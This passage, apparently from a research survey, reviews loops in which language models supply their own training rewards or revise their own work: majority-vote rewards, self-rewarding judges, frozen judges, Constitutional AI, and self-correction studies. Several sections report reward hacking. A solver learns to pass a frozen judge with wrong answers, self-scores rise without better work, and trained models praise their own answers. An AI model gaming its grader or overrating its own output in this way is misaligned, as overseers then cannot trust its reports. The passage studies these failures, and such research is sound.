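Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of the errors in such rewards. Suppose that a model answers a question 16 times. Nine attempts make the same mistake, five are right, and the other two give two further wrong answers. The reward noise is the average distance between the reward $r_i$ that an attempt receives and the reward $r_i^*$ that a perfect grader would give it:

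$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

Here $G$ is 16. With an all-or-nothing vote, the nine wrong attempts get 1 instead of 0 and the five right ones get 0 instead of 1, so the noise is 14/16, or 0.875. A proportional reward gives each attempt the share of attempts that agree with it, which is 9/16 for the common mistake, 5/16 for the right answer and 1/16 for each of the others. The noise is then

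$$\frac{1}{16}\left(9 \cdot \frac{9}{16} + 5 \cdot \frac{11}{16} + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{16}\right) \approx 0.54$$

The difference in noise makes the improvement look larger than it is, because group-relative training compares each reward with the others in its group. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Answer | Attempts | Perfect grader | All-or-nothing vote | Proportional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
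| Common mistake | 9 | −0.67 | +0.88 | +0.80 |
| Right answer | 5 | +1.48 | −1.13 | −0.62 |
| Other mistakes | 2 | −0.67 | −1.13 | −2.04 |

The proportional reward penalises the right answer about half as much as the all-or-nothing vote does, but favours the common mistake nearly as strongly. Tan and colleagues prove that, after this rescaling, the proportional reward is closer than the vote to a perfect grader's reward when the majority is wrong and the right answer is at least as common as every other minority answer. If the right answer is rarer than another minority answer, the vote can be closer.

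Their next measure is the coupling between the reward and the model's own opinion. If $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that the model's own vote would give an attempt, the coupling is

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

The coupling to the all-or-nothing vote is always 1 when the model's own vote sets the reward. In the example, it would be 0.125 if a perfect grader set the rewards. When the majority is right, a perfect grader would also have a coupling of 1. High coupling is therefore harmful only when the majority is wrong, and Tan and colleagues report the two cases separately.

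The last measure compares over-reward, which gives a wrong answer more than a perfect grader would, with under-reward, which gives a right answer less. Let FP be the average over-reward per attempt, FN the average under-reward, and $p_t$ the share of right answers. Then

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The second term is the ratio that random errors would produce if errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers. A negative result means the errors lean towards over-reward.

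In the example, the vote gives $5/9 - 5/11 \approx 0.10$, which is positive even though nine of the 14 errors are over-rewards. An all-or-nothing vote can never give a negative value on a single question, because the majority mistake can't be more common than all the wrong answers together. The bias appears only when questions are combined. If the model also answers a second question correctly in all 16 attempts, there are still five under-rewards and nine over-rewards, but 21 of the 32 answers are now right, so the value becomes $5/9 - 21/11 \approx -1.35$.

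### The arithmetic experiments

Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them to see how each kind of reward error affects training. Because they knew the correct answers, they could start from perfect rewards and add chosen errors. As they flipped more rewards at random, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, until training collapsed. For the same amount of error, the model ended up less accurate when more of the error was over-reward. Both over-reward and under-reward weaken the push towards right answers, but over-reward also pushes the model towards wrong ones. Stronger coupling improved learning when the majority was right and made it worse when the majority was wrong.

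The researchers then trained the model with an ordinary majority vote and corrected some of the rewards along the way.

| Corrected rewards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting about a third of the over-rewards helped as much as correcting every under-reward. This is partly because voting produces more over-rewards than under-rewards, since a wrong majority answer is always at least as common as the right one. The earlier experiment held the amount of error constant, so it is better evidence that over-reward is more harmful.

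Correcting every over-reward sets all the rewards to 0 on questions where the majority is wrong, so the model learns nothing from them. The 96.0% therefore comes from training only on the questions where the vote was right, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. In a separate comparison, training on verified answers reached 93.2%. The model could apparently learn the task from its own correct votes, provided that something outside the model removed the wrong ones.

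### An ensemble of copies

Tan and colleagues' remedy, called RLER, replaces the vote of one model with that of several copies. In the main experiments, two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question eight times, so the total is still 16. The method averages the copies' answer shares and takes the most common answer $m$ as the key. An attempt with answer $y$ then earns

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{p}(y) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y = m]$$

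where $\bar{p}(y)$ is the average share of answer $y$, and the last factor is 1 if $y$ matches the key and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the key, calculated from the vote and from the probabilities that the copies gave to their own text. The reward is close to all-or-nothing when the ensemble is confident and close to proportional when it isn't. When confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer of the attempts that match the key. Each copy learns from a different part of the questions, which helps the copies to diverge, and after training the researchers merge their weights into a single model.

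The next table compares RLER with the best earlier method in which the model supplies its own rewards, and with training on verified answers.

| Model and test | Before | Best earlier method | RLER | Verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 25.7 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same six tests | 13.5 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.7 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
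| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic (four copies) | 41.5 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 93.2 |

Tan and colleagues describe the first result as 6.2% better than the best earlier method and 3.6% worse than training on verified answers. These relative differences equal 2.2 and 1.4 points. The earlier method in that row is *Co-rewarding*, which checks answers against the majority answer to a rephrased question or takes the answer key from a slowly changing copy of the model.

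In arithmetic, RLER remained almost 22 points behind training on verified answers. Models may have seen questions from public tests before, so the researchers created the arithmetic problems themselves, which may make this comparison more informative. Voting can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 89.2% of the arithmetic problems. This share fell to 60.2% after training with an ordinary vote and 75.8% with RLER, but rose to 95.5% with verified answers.

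The copies still share errors because they all start from the same weights and differ only through random sampling and separate training. At the start of training, the ensemble's majority answer was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than an average copy. The advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through and then shrank to 2.1. When the majority was wrong, an average of 9.9 of the 16 attempts gave that wrong answer. Each copy contributes only eight attempts, so both copies must often have made the same mistake. On these questions, RLER's selection of attempts reduced the reward noise only from 65.5% to 50.5%.

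Using more copies did little to change this. With the total number of attempts fixed at 16, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.5 with two copies, 37.6 with four and 37.2 with eight, while memory use grew with each copy. An ensemble can stop one copy's chance mistakes from reinforcing themselves, but if the base model wrongly answers that Mercury is the hottest planet, every copy starts with the same error. Models from different companies would probably help more, though Kim and colleagues found that even those share many mistakes.

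The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey concludes that such methods make a loop less likely to confirm its own errors but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an external tool to check the answers before the vote decides the reward, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

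## Self-rewarding loops, in which the model scores its own answers

Agreement rewards only work when two answers can match exactly. A travel plan or a letter of apology has no final result to compare, so a loop that trains on such requests needs another way to grade. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues had the model write a score for each of its own answers. Because the same model was both solver and judge, training on those scores changed both.

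### The algorithm

The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and two small sets of human data. One contained 3,200 requests with good answers written by people. The other was meant to teach judging, but it ranked answers without giving scores or reasons. The researchers therefore had an early version of the model write a short justification and a score for each answer, and kept the results that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some of the many examples that scored 4, the most common score. This left 1,630 examples of judging.

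Training on both sets produced the first model. Each later round then went as follows:

1. A model writes new requests, with a few existing ones as examples.
2. The current model answers each request four times.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the system takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless the scores tie.
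5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The first pass through these steps used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. In the main experiments a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the requests, so the model in training was solver and judge but not proposer. Training only on highly scored answers, without the rejected ones, did not help.

The judge scores each answer by adding up points from a written scale. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the request, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organized and written in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being perfectly tailored to the request and reflecting expert knowledge. No point is specifically for being correct, so a fluent explanation of why Mercury, rather than Venus, is the hottest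 planet could earn all five if the judge made the same mistake.

The wording of the scale made a large difference. Before any training in judging, the model ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time with this scale, but only 26.6% of the time with one that described five levels of quality as multiple-choice options. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second scale probably produced many ties. Averaging three scores reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that affects all three, such as a preference for long answers.

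### Gains that depend on the grader

The table shows the model's results over three rounds, the first using only human data. In the AlpacaEval 2 test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The last three tests have answer keys.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, relative to round 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
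| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| MMLU | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The third model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. GPT-4 also preferred each new model to the one before it in direct comparisons. The third model won 47.7% of its comparisons with the second, lost 12.5% and tied the rest. But the model did not improve on the tests with answer keys, and it got slightly worse on two of them. Yuan and colleagues expected little change on these tests because the requests they used for training had little to do with school mathematics or factual questions. They suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics, and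 has the judge assess individual reasoning steps instead.

GPT-4 did not supply the training scores, but it may be biased towards the same kinds of answers as the judge that did. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings, and that this may explain part of the gain. They used a second outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the results also partly reflect its biases. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they too favoured the later models. But people can also prefer long answers, and 50 requests are too few to measure the gain precisely.

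Better evidence comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, which repeated the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a control on length. When several answers scored close to the top, the system chose the shortest as the preferred answer in the training pair. Over four rounds, the average answer length stayed within about 6% of the original model's, while the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 35.5%. So the method can raise an outside judge's scores without making answers much longer. The length control doesn't rule out other biases that the model and the judge may share, such as a preference for headings or a confident tone.

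The judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment seemed to improve too. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% in the first round to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the later rounds contained no new examples of judging. The human data had helped much more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. People wrote the answers in this test, so the result is little evidence about leniency, because a judge could get better at ranking human answers while still accepting its own mistakes.

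### When most answers get top marks

A uniform bonus for the model's own answers is harmless in preference training only if the raised scores still fit on the scale. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge adds two points to each. On a five-point scale the scores become 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the three best answers can no longer be ranked against each other.

If the judge gives a share $s$ of answers the top score, and scores each answer once and independently, all four answers to a request receive the top score with probability $s^4$. That is about 13% when $s$ is 0.6 and 66% when $s$ is 0.9. At 0.9, the loop would have to throw away about two thirds of its requests, even if one answer was much worse than the others.

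A longer rating scale doesn't necessarily help a model tell answers apart. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a language model rated answers from 1 to 10 and gave nearly all of them a 7, 8 or 9. In 42.8% of pairs, both answers received the same rating. Stranges and Yang instead have the judge describe what an answer lacks. A separate program then rates the answer by how similar in meaning it is to this description. Only 2% of pairs tied under this system. However, an answer automatically gets the maximum rating if the judge finds nothing missing, so an answer whose only mistakes are ones the judge can't detect would still get it.

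*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tries to improve the judge by training it along with the solver. The model writes several judgements of the same answer, then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares them in pairs. The better and worse judgements form preference pairs, as do the better and worse answers. The model trained on both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and only on answer pairs in the third. Its length-adjusted win rate reached 39.4%, about four points higher than with the length-controlled version of the original method.

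But training the judge also made its scores less informative. The judge tended to give higher scores as training went on, and these clustered near the top of the five-point scale, where further improvement is hard to detect. The meta-judge's choice also depended partly on which judgement came first. The judge improved little at assessing answers by other models. These problems are plausible when one model fills every role. If the model wrongly identifies Mercury as the hottest planet, then as meta-judge it will prefer the judgement that approves of "Mercury", so another layer of judging doesn't add any knowledge.

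### Trusting the scores less

In 2024, Wang, He and colleagues (not the team that studied the reliability of majority votes) introduced another approach, CREAM. They found that in models of around seven billion parameters, the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds, and they suspected that errors in the scores were accumulating. CREAM therefore has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. When the two rankings disagree, it treats the scores as less reliable and weakens the training signal.

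Let $C$ be the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, and let $z$ be the margin by which the model in training favours the supposedly better answer. CREAM then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -C \log \sigma(z) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-z)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term pushes the model towards the preferred answer and the second pushes it back. If the two rankings agree completely, $C$ is 1 and the formula is ordinary DPO, which always rewards a larger margin. If they agree on five pairs in six, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 5/6$, and beyond that point training reduces the margin. If they agree on half, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference at all.

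This is a sensible way to deal with scores that change from round to round, but it doesn't protect against a stable error, because two successive versions of a model will usually agree that "Mercury" is the better answer.

A loop can also work without written scores. In the training procedure that Fu and colleagues describe, the reward for each answer is its log-probability under the current model, which is a form of sharpening. If every round has its full effect, an answer that starts out twice as probable as another is 256 times as probable after three rounds. These rewards don't bunch together at a maximum score, but they measure only how predictable an answer is to the model. The guarantee that such a loop gradually loses the influence of its starting point shouldn't be assumed to hold for a model that writes scores out of five.

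### A judge that stays the same

In all these methods the judge changes from round to round. One could instead keep a copy of the original model as the judge and train only the solver. This prevents the judge from increasingly inflating its scores, but it also prevents the judge from becoming more accurate, and over many rounds the solver can learn to exploit its errors.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), also known as RLSR, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues studied a frozen judge on problems with checkable answers, so they could see when it was wrong. Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, the solver can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. The solver and the judge were both Qwen2.5-7B. The judge saw only the final answer, so the solver couldn't sway it with commentary, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

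The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with each set. With three of the four, the solver then found kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, and the reward kept rising while real performance suffered. Only the most explicit instructions prevented this, and with them the solver improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked every answer. The researchers had developed these instructions by looking for wrong answers that the judge accepted and revising the wording, which they could do because a program could check the puzzles. A developer without such a program would find it much harder to know which instructions were safe.

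The second task was calculus. On a set of simple integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones. The solver started out with 54% of its answers correct, apart from errors in formatting. About 9% of the answers that earned a reward would therefore have been wrong:

$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.1}{0.46 \times 0.1 + 0.54 \times 0.9} \approx 0.086$$

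The solver kept improving, as expected when the judge accepts right answers nine times as often as wrong ones. But the judge gradually accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, although its weights never changed. The solver may have learned to exploit the judge, as in Countdown. Or the solver's remaining mistakes may increasingly have been the kind the judge accepts, as in the worked example with two kinds of question. Also, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were cases where it accepted a correct answer in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

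Finally, Simonds and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write practice integrals, solve them and judge the solutions, without any outside check during training. They tested the solver on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest for university students. It reached 43%, which they describe as an 8% improvement over the original model, and then stopped improving. GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, each worth five points, so the lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of a problem.

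The researchers think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau and suggest updating it during training. They may be right, but the solver could also have run out of useful practice problems, or reached the limit of what a model of its size can learn this way. In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger version of the Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning. This solver rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o was also much harder to fool, although it was worse than the solver at the exam. Since the solver and the judge both changed, the run doesn't show which change removed the plateau. Training the same solver with several judges would isolate the judge's effect.

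### Frozen and changing judges compared

Stranges and Yang trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their own rating system, once with a frozen copy of the model as the judge and once with the model being trained as its own judge. They expected the frozen judge to be more stable, because a changing judge's standards shift while the solver is being trained to meet them. They also trained one model on ordinary ratings out of 10 and another on random ratings. GPT-4o mini then compared 1,000 answers from each trained model with answers from the original model.

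| Training signal | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 49.9% |
| Ratings out of 10 | 50.1% |
| Missing-content ratings, changing judge | 51.3% |
| Missing-content ratings, frozen judge | 52.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, more than twice the gap between the two judges. The experiment is also a weak test of either judge, because training hardly improved the model in any version, and even the ordinary ratings did no better than random ones.

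The frozen judge led to a larger fall in the training loss, 0.0059 compared with 0.0033, and made the model's output less random. But a lower loss only means that the model learned to follow its judge's preferences more closely. A solver that had learned to exploit a frozen judge would also have a lower loss.

There is therefore little evidence that either a frozen or a changing judge is better in general, but they seem to fail in different ways. When the solver exploits a frozen judge, scores given under the original judging instructions start to disagree with an outside check, which a developer can notice by occasionally checking some answers by hand. With a changing judge, a higher average score may mean that the answers improved or that the judge became more lenient. A developer can tell which by having an early copy of the judge score the new answers too, unless the early copy's own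 biases are the problem.

### One model in all three roles

Multi-Agent Evolve, a 2025 method by Chen, Wang and colleagues, trains one model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores both the questions and the answers, and the solver's reward is the score for its answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge rates its question highly and when the solver scores badly on it. The method improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on a range of tests by an average of 4.54%.

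The reward for difficulty encourages questions that can't be answered, as R-Zero's does. Only the judge's rating of the question discourages this, and the judge may fail to detect missing information as easily as the solver does. The judge's own reward depends only on whether it replies in the required format, so training doesn't directly make its scores more accurate. The scores can still change, because all three roles share weights.

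*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the grading criteria altogether. After each answer, Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, had to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself (such as whether it has feelings), moral dilemmas or the risks of AI. In half of the 60 runs, the question told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the question only asked what reward the answer deserved. The model earned extra reward for naming a valid number, regardless of how high it was.

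All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and some produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba. After training, one model called itself Llama-3 and another the Guardian Angel of China. Some models learned to praise their own work, with lines such as "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10."

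The way group-relative training rescales rewards probably explains part of this. Each prompt had 16 answers. Suppose 15 of them receive an 8 and one, by chance, receives a 9. The usual formula gives that one an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26, the same as if the others had received a 0. A meaningless one-point difference can therefore have a large effect on the model. If the favoured answer happened to mention a love of the universe, later answers will mention it slightly more often, and the judge, which has the same weights, may start to score such answers higher. In another run, a different accident would push the model in a different direction.

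The original model was also a poor judge. When asked to rate its own answers to a separate set of prompts, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 cases, and 42 of those 71 ratings were the maximum of 9. The rating question followed the answer in the same conversation, so the judge's input included any praise within the answer. To avoid this, Simonds and colleagues had shown their judge only the final answer.

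Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear how much the drift depends on the prompts, the size of the model or the missing criteria. Claims about feelings are particularly hard to interpret because many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, though Zhong excluded the models that did this excessively when counting such claims. Prompts about a model's inner life have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether free self-scoring would make a model worse at arithmetic. It does show how far a loop can drift when neither a person nor a program has defined what a good answer is.

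### A critic that also learns from checked answers

Developers can limit this drift by giving the judge some problems on which its mistakes can be detected. Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, combines automatic checks with self-grading. For mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can check, the result of the check determines the reward. For open-ended requests, the model compares its own answers in pairs against written criteria, some general and some written by people for particular kinds of request.

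Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training, using the model's latest answers to the checkable tasks. These tasks have known outcomes, so the critic can learn which answers were right instead of relying on its earlier judgements. If the model wrongly treats an algebra step as valid, a program that rejects the results can correct both the solver and the critic. Moonshot hopes that a critic that improves at judging mathematics and code will also get better at judging a letter or a travel plan. That is plausible for flaws such as contradictions or ignored instructions, but less so for taste, since no checkable task would reveal that the critic scores long answers too highly.

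Moonshot uses explicit rules to address some of these preferences. The rules penalize answers that open by complimenting the user or the question, and answers that explain why they are good. The second rule would count against the self-praise in Zhong's runs. Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria can favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The critic may therefore penalize a solver for expressing justified doubt.

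## Self-critique loops, in which the model revises its own work

In a self-critique loop, the model describes what is wrong with an answer and then tries to write a better one, whereas a score can only rank answers that the solver has already written. Developers can run the loop while a user waits for a reply. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a bad revision affects only that answer. They can also train the model on the revised answers so that it learns to give them straight away. Training keeps whatever the revision changed, including any mistakes it introduced. *ScRPO* (2025) notes that most self-reflection methods work only at the time of use, and builds reflection into reinforcement learning instead.

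### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model on revised answers to make a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and gave it 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful replies. A language model had written about three quarters of these requests.

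The model answered each request, criticized its answer and rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, the model replies that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its revision advises against doing so. The model revised each answer four times, following one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

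In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a "feedback model" chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers used these choices, along with people's choices of the more helpful answers, to train a preference model, which scores answers. Its scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

People wrote the principles, but the model has to interpret them in each case because they are broad. For example, one calls for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model interprets the principles when it writes the critique, writes the revision, and chooses between two answers. If it hasn't learned that two cleaning products release a toxic gas when mixed, it will probably miss the danger at all three steps, and training won't correct an answer that recommends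 mixing them.

The critiques seem to have contributed little. In samples from the largest model, they were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, according to a preference model trained on human judgements. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the human-written instruction to remove harmful content, which was not in the original request.

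Too much training exaggerated the feedback model's preferences. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Having the feedback model reason before choosing made it nearly certain of almost every choice, and its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the assistant's answers less extreme.

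Crowdworkers still judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request, while the older labels had often rewarded evasion.

### Revision without outside feedback

Harm is partly a matter of judgement, so it is easier to see what revision does on questions with known answers. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the chance that revision corrects a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after revision is

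$$A' = A(1-s) + (1-A)\,c$$

Revision improves accuracy only if $c/s$ is greater than $A/(1-A)$, where $c$ is the probability that the model corrects a wrong answer, $s$ is the probability that it spoils a right one, and $A$ is its accuracy before revision. A model that starts out 95.5% accurate must be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. (They are a different team from those behind *R-Zero* and the work on sharpening.) Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table shows accuracy with and without that help on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice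 test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds of revision, no help | Revision that stops at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | – |

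Stopping at the correct answer sets $s$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. On a multiple-choice test, a model asked to try again can also rule out its last choice and guess from fewer options.

Without this help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. If revising meant answering the question afresh, corrections and new errors would balance out on average, so the request for a review evidently did some harm itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request biases the model towards changing its answer. The wording also mattered. When they only asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy fell by half a percentage point on each test, or one question out of 200.

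They also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. One task was to write a text using a long list of concepts. With an earlier study's instructions, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer first prompt produced a score of 81.8 without revision, and revising those texts lowered the score to 75.1. As with Constitutional AI, the useful information was in the instructions people wrote for the revision.

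### Self-scores that rise without better work

Repeated revision also affects how highly a model rates its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this over ten rounds. (They are not the team that studied translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*.) They define self-bias as the average difference between the score $\hat\theta_i$ that a model is expected to give its own output and the true score $\theta_i$:

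$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

This measures overestimation, and doesn't separate leniency from poor grading in general.

Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The researchers also tested some of them on competition mathematics and on writing texts that had to include about 30 given concepts. Each translation starts with a score of 0 and loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers usually used an automatic measure in place of the true score, but a graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before and after the ten rounds of revision.

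| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in any of the translations. In one case, GPT-4 turned a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes into one about four rats that had developed it. GPT-4 revised the translation twice, changing the phrasing but keeping the mistake, and its own score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0. Fluency did improve across the translations, according to a separate program.

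The bias could have grown without the models becoming more lenient, because the loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, so the score could never fall. Suppose a judge is unbiased but makes random errors with a standard deviation of three points. If the original and all ten revisions are equally good, the highest-scored version will be overrated by about 4.8 points on average. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without revision when models chose the best of several translations by their own scores. Llama 2's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. A loop that trains a model on its own highest-scored answers selects them in the same way.

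The models did much better with feedback from a program that could see a correct translation. The program reported where each error was, what kind it was and how serious, but not how to fix it. All three models that the researchers tested this way improved, and GPT-4 correctly translated the reference to four-month-old mice within two revisions. It could translate the sentence but had not noticed which parts were wrong. This is a best case, since a developer who already has a correct translation hardly needs the model's.

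Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether people agree when a model's scores for its own writing improve. The same model revised 23 college application essays five times each and scored them. People with a background in the humanities rated the essays on the same scale of 1 to 10, each seeing at most one version of any essay. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but people's ratings of its later versions were improving.

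A second copy of GPT-3.5 judged each version in a new conversation and gave scores close to the human ratings, so the inflated scores depended on what the judge had seen earlier. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the editor and judge could see different numbers of past revisions, even though one of them then had more information than before. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads the model to misread the scoring guide in the same way in both roles. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution but probably not sufficient, because the bias still grew when Xu and colleagues showed their models only the most recent version or feedback.

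### What has changed with reasoning models

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers to train models that reason at length, and these models often check and correct themselves before they reply. Tsui found little or no self-correction blind spot in them. This is partly because their training uses an outside answer key, which the earlier loops lacked, to reward checks that lead to the right result.

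Much of the benefit seems to come before the model has finished its first solution. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first and final answers in the reasoning of eight reasoning models and found that further reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely corrected it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look would presumably be more useful. *FoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In the first solution, 67.1% of the model's reactions to errors were true corrections and 32.4% were only apparent ones. In later solutions to the same problem, apparent corrections and refusals to correct dominated.

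Researchers disagree about which step fails. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that models have more trouble finding errors than fixing them, which fits GPT-4's success with the mice once a program had marked the errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares models with people doing the same revisions and finds that the weak step varies by task and by model. It also finds that revising works much like answering again when the revision request contains no new information. Such revision makes little overall difference on questions with right answers, but it makes answers to subjective tasks more alike.

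### Agents that judge their own progress

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, often has to decide whether its last change helped. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when different judges make that decision. The agent edited a web application's sign-up pages to attract more users. After each change, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether there was a clear sign-up button. The researchers isolated the agent from the simulator and checked in every run that the agent could not access it.

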